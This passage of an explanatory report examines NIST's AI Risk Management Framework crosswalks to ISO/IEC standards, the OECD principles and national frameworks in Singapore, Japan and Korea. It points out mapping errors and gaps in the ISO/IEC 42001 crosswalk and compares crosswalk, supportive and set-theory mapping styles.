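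The questionnaire is better at finding gaps than at comparing companies. An organisation with high scores for Govern and low scores for the other functions may have written policies that its staff do not carry out. Evaluators must give evidence for each score, so others can check their reasoning. But Dotan and colleagues expect evaluators to differ widely over what counts as evidence and how much credit it deserves, so a company's 4 from one evaluator may not be better than a competitor's 3 from another.

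The model could still help with the kind of evaluation Lane describes. The AI RMF has no threshold for adoption, so researchers cannot simply divide companies into users and non-users. If trained evaluators could agree on the scores, researchers could check whether independently measured errors fell more at companies whose scores rose.

Dotan and colleagues also cite figures that provide a rough baseline for measuring changes in practice. They cover large companies in 2022, the year before NIST published the framework. 76% reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy on the subject, but only 9% reported practices such as documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Repeating the count would show whether these practices have spread, but not whether the AI RMF was the reason.

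## The crosswalks to ISO standards, the OECD principles and national frameworks

Anyone can write a crosswalk and email NIST a short description and a link. NIST staff then check it against three conditions before they add it to the public list, NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. A crosswalk must:

- map parts of the AI RMF to a resource that people can use online without charge
- reflect the contents of the AI RMF accurately
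- contain no advertising for a product or service.

NIST adds that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other resource, or that either document covers everything in the other. The conditions do not require the crosswalk's writer to represent the other document accurately or to consult its publisher.

The list has 12 entries. NIST credits three to itself, all from 2023, and the rest to outside organisations such as Microsoft, the US standards body INCITS and the Japanese AI Safety Institute.

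### The condition that the other resource be free

Five of the 12 entries map to ISO/IEC standards, which usually cost money. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical Australian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, costs 242.18 Australian dollars. ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which gives guidance on risk management, costs €156.09 as a PDF.

These entries break NIST's first condition if it is read literally, and the list contains no explanation. NIST may have meant that the crosswalk itself should be free, but its wording clearly refers to the other resource. Still, leaving out the ISO standards would make little sense because aligning with international standards is the Roadmap's first priority.

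A company that has not bought ISO/IEC 42001 gets only clause numbers and titles from the crosswalk. A free sample of the standard includes the main text up to clause 6.1.4 but not Annex B, which the crosswalk cites for 60 of the 72 subcategories.

### How detailed the crosswalks are

| Other document | Part of NIST's guidance | Part of the other document | Provider and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, proposed EU AI Act and two US documents | 7 trustworthiness characteristics | Principles and similar phrases | NIST, January 2023 |
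| ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management | 4 functions | Clauses | INCITS/AI, August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment | 19 categories | Clauses | INCITS/AI, August 2025 |
| AI Verify, from Singapore | 19 categories | Testing processes | NIST, October 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems | 72 subcategories | Clauses and annex guidance | Microsoft, undated |
| AI Verify, for generative AI | Single actions in the Generative AI Profile | Testing processes | Singapore, May 2025 |

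The ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk on NIST's website has only four rows, one for each function. The clause on recording and reporting appears under Map, Measure and Manage, so a reader still has to search three functions for the relevant outcome. One helpful note explains the notation, and another lists the clause on communication and consultation as having no match in the AI RMF. That is debatable, since Govern 5 is about engaging with the people involved in or affected by AI.

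The ISO/IEC 42005 crosswalk, also on NIST's website, is more useful because of its gaps. It has no match for eight of the 19 categories, including all four under Manage, so a company can see that it will still have to deal with a system's effects after an impact assessment has identified them.

#### The OECD principles and the three government texts

NIST's broadest crosswalk compares the seven trustworthiness characteristics with four texts: the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the EU AI Act as proposed, Executive Order 13960 on federal agencies' use of AI, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from the Biden White House. Many of the matches just pair similar words, such as "safe" with the OECD's "safety" and "valid and reliable" with its "robustness".

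The table starts from NIST's characteristics, so it leaves out any OECD principle that has no counterpart among them. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a proposal for adapting the AI RMF to Canadian law, lists five OECD principles. The first, that AI should benefit people and the planet, is missing from NIST's table. According to *Global AI Governance* (2025), a guide by the law firm Bradley, the OECD revised its Recommendation in 2023 and 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. NIST's comparison predates both revisions.

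INCITS used a better layout for its crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5339, a standard on AI applications. The copy on NIST's website leaves a blank wherever a term in one list has no match in the other. "Safe" and "privacy-enhanced" have no match in the ISO/IEC list, and controllability, predictability and dependability have none in the AI RMF.

#### Singapore, Japan and Korea

AI Verify is a voluntary scheme from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) that companies use to assess their own AI systems through software tests and process checks. The crosswalk (NIST, 2023) lists the AI Verify processes relevant to each category of the AI RMF. It leaves out the software tests because the AI RMF has no testing software to match them with (Future of Privacy Forum, *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*). The tests can still help companies achieve the AI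 RMF's outcomes, for example by producing the fairness measurements that the Playbook suggests under Measure 2.11.

IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is the most detailed on the list. It uses the identifiers in the Generative AI Profile to match individual actions with individual processes. The matches are not always precise, however, as 19 different actions share one process, Accountability 9.10.1.

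Japan's AI Safety Institute produced two crosswalks between the AI RMF and the country's AI guidelines for business, one on terminology and, five months later, one on concepts. This order is sensible because two documents can use the same word for different things. In December 2024, Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association mapped its guidebook for developing trustworthy AI to the AI RMF.

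### ISO/IEC 42001 and its annexes

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. It shares its basic structure with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company certified under one of those can reuse much of its paperwork. Dhiman (2026) compares the standard with the AI RMF and the EU AI Act in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, and reports that a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year.

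The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and use the word "shall". Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for keeping risks in check, and Annex B has guidance on carrying out each one. Clause 6.1.3 of the standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), explains how an organisation uses the annexes. For the company whose software sorts patients' messages by urgency, the steps would be:

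1. It decides how to treat a risk, for example by reducing the number of misfiled urgent messages.
2. It works out which controls it needs and compares them with Annex A, in case it has forgotten any.
3. It considers the guidance in Annex B for those controls.
4. It writes a "statement of applicability", with reasons for including or excluding each control.
5. It draws up a treatment plan, and the responsible managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

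A company can leave out an Annex A control if it can justify doing so. Annex B is even less strict. ISO and IEC call both annexes "normative", meaning they are part of the standard's formal content, but *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, explains that Annex B mostly uses "should". An organisation has to consider the guidance but need not follow every word.

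### Checking the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk

The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk maps the AI RMF to the final draft of the standard. A flyer, INCITS/NIST's *AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Crosswalk* (2023), advertises a 28 September 2023 workshop on using the crosswalk, nearly three months before the standard came out.

The crosswalk cites guidance from Annex B rather than controls from Annex A. The numbers correspond, so B.3.2 is the guidance for control A.3.2, and a reader can find the control by changing the B to an A. The crosswalk has no note explaining this. Someone preparing for certification would need the A number, since the statement of applicability covers controls.

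The early start did little damage to the numbering. All the clause numbers in the crosswalk exist in the published standard, and the mappers used all 38 items of guidance at least once. But some numbers have the wrong titles, and NIST's review did not catch them. The copy on NIST's website has these slips:

| Row | What the crosswalk contains | What the published standard contains |
|---|---|---|
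| Map 1.4 | "B.2.2 Customers" | B.2.2 is "AI policy"; "Customers" is B.10.4 |
| Govern 3.2 | "B.3.2 Management review inputs" | B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities"; "Management review inputs" is 9.3.2 |
| Map 1.5 | "6.1.1 Objective" | 6.1.1 is "General"; "Objective" is B.6.1.1 |
| Govern 5.2 | Two rows with different clauses | Not applicable |

A reader can correct some of these. Map 1.5 is about risk tolerance, and clause 6.1.1 requires criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, so the number is presumably right and the title wrong. Govern 3.2 is about people's roles in overseeing AI, which fits B.3.2. Map 1.4 is about a system's business value, and either the number or the title could be right. The second Govern 5.2 row adds one clause, on operation and monitoring, and looks like an overflow from the first, but it could cause problems in compliance software that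 expects one row per subcategory.

The crosswalk also leaves out parts of the standard. Every AI RMF subcategory has at least one match, but no row cites clause 4.2 (the needs of interested parties), 6.3 (planning of changes) or 8.1 (operational planning and control). An auditor would check all three, and a company that used the crosswalk to get from the AI RMF to certification would miss them unless it also read the standard.

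### Would Govern 1.6 produce an inventory?

The crosswalk pairs Govern 1.6, on the inventory of AI systems, with B.4.2 to B.4.6, which cover documenting resources in general, then data, tools, computing and people in particular.

The first of these controls, which the consultancy AvISO quotes, requires an organisation to "identify and document relevant resources" needed at the different stages of an AI system's life. The guidance lists examples such as the system's components, training data, hardware and staff with the right expertise.

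Suppose a hospital has three AI systems: one that sorts messages, one that reads scans, and a scheduling tool that a department bought without telling anyone. If the hospital follows the five clauses for the first two systems, it will have a thorough file on each but still not know about the third. An inventory is partly meant to catch such omissions, but an organisation can document the resources only of systems it already knows about.

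If the hospital had a file on every system, it could turn the file names into a list in an afternoon. So the five clauses help, but they do not require a single list, a check that the list is complete, or a ranking by risk. A good inventory could also have one line per system and nothing about hardware or staff.

The crosswalk may match Govern 1.6 with B.4 because both mention resources, but Govern 1.6 is about resources for keeping an inventory, whereas B.4 is about keeping a record of resources. Clause 4.1, which the crosswalk does not cite in this row, would have been at least as good a match. It requires an organisation to consider the purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and to determine its role for each, which it can hardly do without knowing what those systems are.

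### The case for crosswalks

Crosswalks can save a lot of repeated work. Dhiman describes companies where the security team pursues ISO certification, engineers use the AI RMF and lawyers read the EU AI Act, each with its own inventory, risk register and monitoring reports. A crosswalk shows these teams where one record could serve more than one framework. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk cites the guidance on verifying and validating a system under 12 subcategories, so a company with a good test report can start by checking whether the report covers those 12 outcomes.

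The other main benefit is a shared vocabulary. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argues that the Singapore crosswalk shows governments can find a common language for voluntary frameworks that look different at first. A firm active in both the United States and Singapore might then need to explain its safeguards only once.

These savings depend on the quality of the matches. For Measure 2.2, on tests that involve human subjects, the only match is the guidance on verification and validation. A company would have to read that guidance to find out whether it covers protecting human subjects.

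### What a pairing leaves out

NIST's own specialists, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), define a crosswalk in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* as a mapping that shows only that two items are related. Its basic weakness is that it does not show whether the items are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a step towards the other. They suggest two more informative styles of mapping.

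In the supportive style, the mapper chooses a relationship such as "supports", "equivalent" or "contrary". For "supports", the mapper can also specify whether the first item is one way to achieve the second ("example of"), a necessary part of it ("integral to") or something that must come before it ("precedes").

The set theory style has five options for how item A relates to item B: subset, superset, equal, intersecting or no relationship. The mapper also states whether the comparison is about wording, meaning or practical result. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical NIST outcomes on managing credentials, one for "users" and the other for "individuals". The outcomes only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if the documents use the two words for the same people.

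The pairing of Govern 1.6 with B.4.2 would be labelled differently in each of these styles. In set theory terms, the two intersect in meaning, since each has content that the other lacks. In the supportive style, B.4.2 supports Govern 1.6 as an "example of", because an organisation could build an inventory without it. From either label, a company could tell that its ISO paperwork alone is not enough to mark Govern 1.6 as complete.

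Scarfone and colleagues also advise mappers to record who the mapping is for, the reason for each match and how complete the mapping is meant to be, and to have other experts review a sample. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk has none of this information. Scarfone and colleagues think the method should work for any subject, but NIST designed it for its cybersecurity and privacy publications, so nobody has to use it for the AI RMF. INCITS/AI's two crosswalks of August 2025 came out 18 months after the method was published and still only pair items.

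The simpler approach is defensible. Scarfone and colleagues themselves recommend crosswalks for mappers with few resources. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk has more than 250 pairs, and experts would need a lot of time and argument to label each one.

The labels can also fail to distinguish close matches from loose ones. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies the set theory style to the AI RMF and adds a score for the strength of each match. It pairs Govern 1.6 with a nearly identical control that requires an inventory of AI systems, and with a much less similar one on classifying data and assets. Both matches get "intersects with" and a score of 5, so the scale adds little to a plain crosswalk.

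Some differences would remain even with perfect labels. Dhiman points out that the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in legal force, in what they govern and in how they treat risk. The Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk mainly because that use is on a list. A bank using the AI RMF measures the risk itself and might decide that it is low, but good evidence for that assessment would not take the software off the EU's list. An ISO certificate wouldn't either, because it covers how the bank manages AI rather than whether one product meets the law.

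Dhiman instead proposes a single library of controls and evidence that keeps the three verdicts on risk separate. This avoids a false match, but Dhiman has not yet tested the library in the field.

### When one side changes

NIST compared its trustworthiness characteristics with the EU AI Act in January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force that August. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. They also agreed to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI practices involving non-consensual sexual images of people. NIST's table still calls the Act "proposed" and is still labelled "Draft for Comment".

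The general matches still hold fairly well. The final Act includes requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which correspond to rows in NIST's table. But the table has no article numbers, dates or prohibitions, so a company cannot use it to find out what the law requires or when.

NIST handled a change better with the ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk. It published the first version (*Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894*, 2023) on 26 January 2023, based on the final draft of the standard, and the finished standard came out 11 days later. In August 2025, INCITS/AI supplied a replacement based on the published text. NIST now marks the old version "superseded" but keeps it on the list, so a company that relied on it can see what changed. The drawback is that the replacement took two and a half years to arrive.

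More frequent updates take substantial work. Etemad's catalogue for Canada grew from 31 controls in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026, partly because of new rules and findings from regulators. NIST's list has no schedule for reviewing crosswalks and no indication of who should update one if its author stops maintaining it.

The revision of the AI RMF could affect every crosswalk entry. If NIST removes references to climate change, as the White House has recommended, the row for Measure 2.12 on environmental impact may lose its NIST entry. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 would still require an organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to its AI management system, so a new crosswalk would need some way to show an ISO requirement with no NIST counterpart.

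NIST could make the transition easier by mapping version 1.0 to the new version in the set theory style, which Scarfone and colleagues recommend for comparing editions of a standard. Crosswalk writers could then keep the rows for subcategories marked "equal" and recheck only the others.
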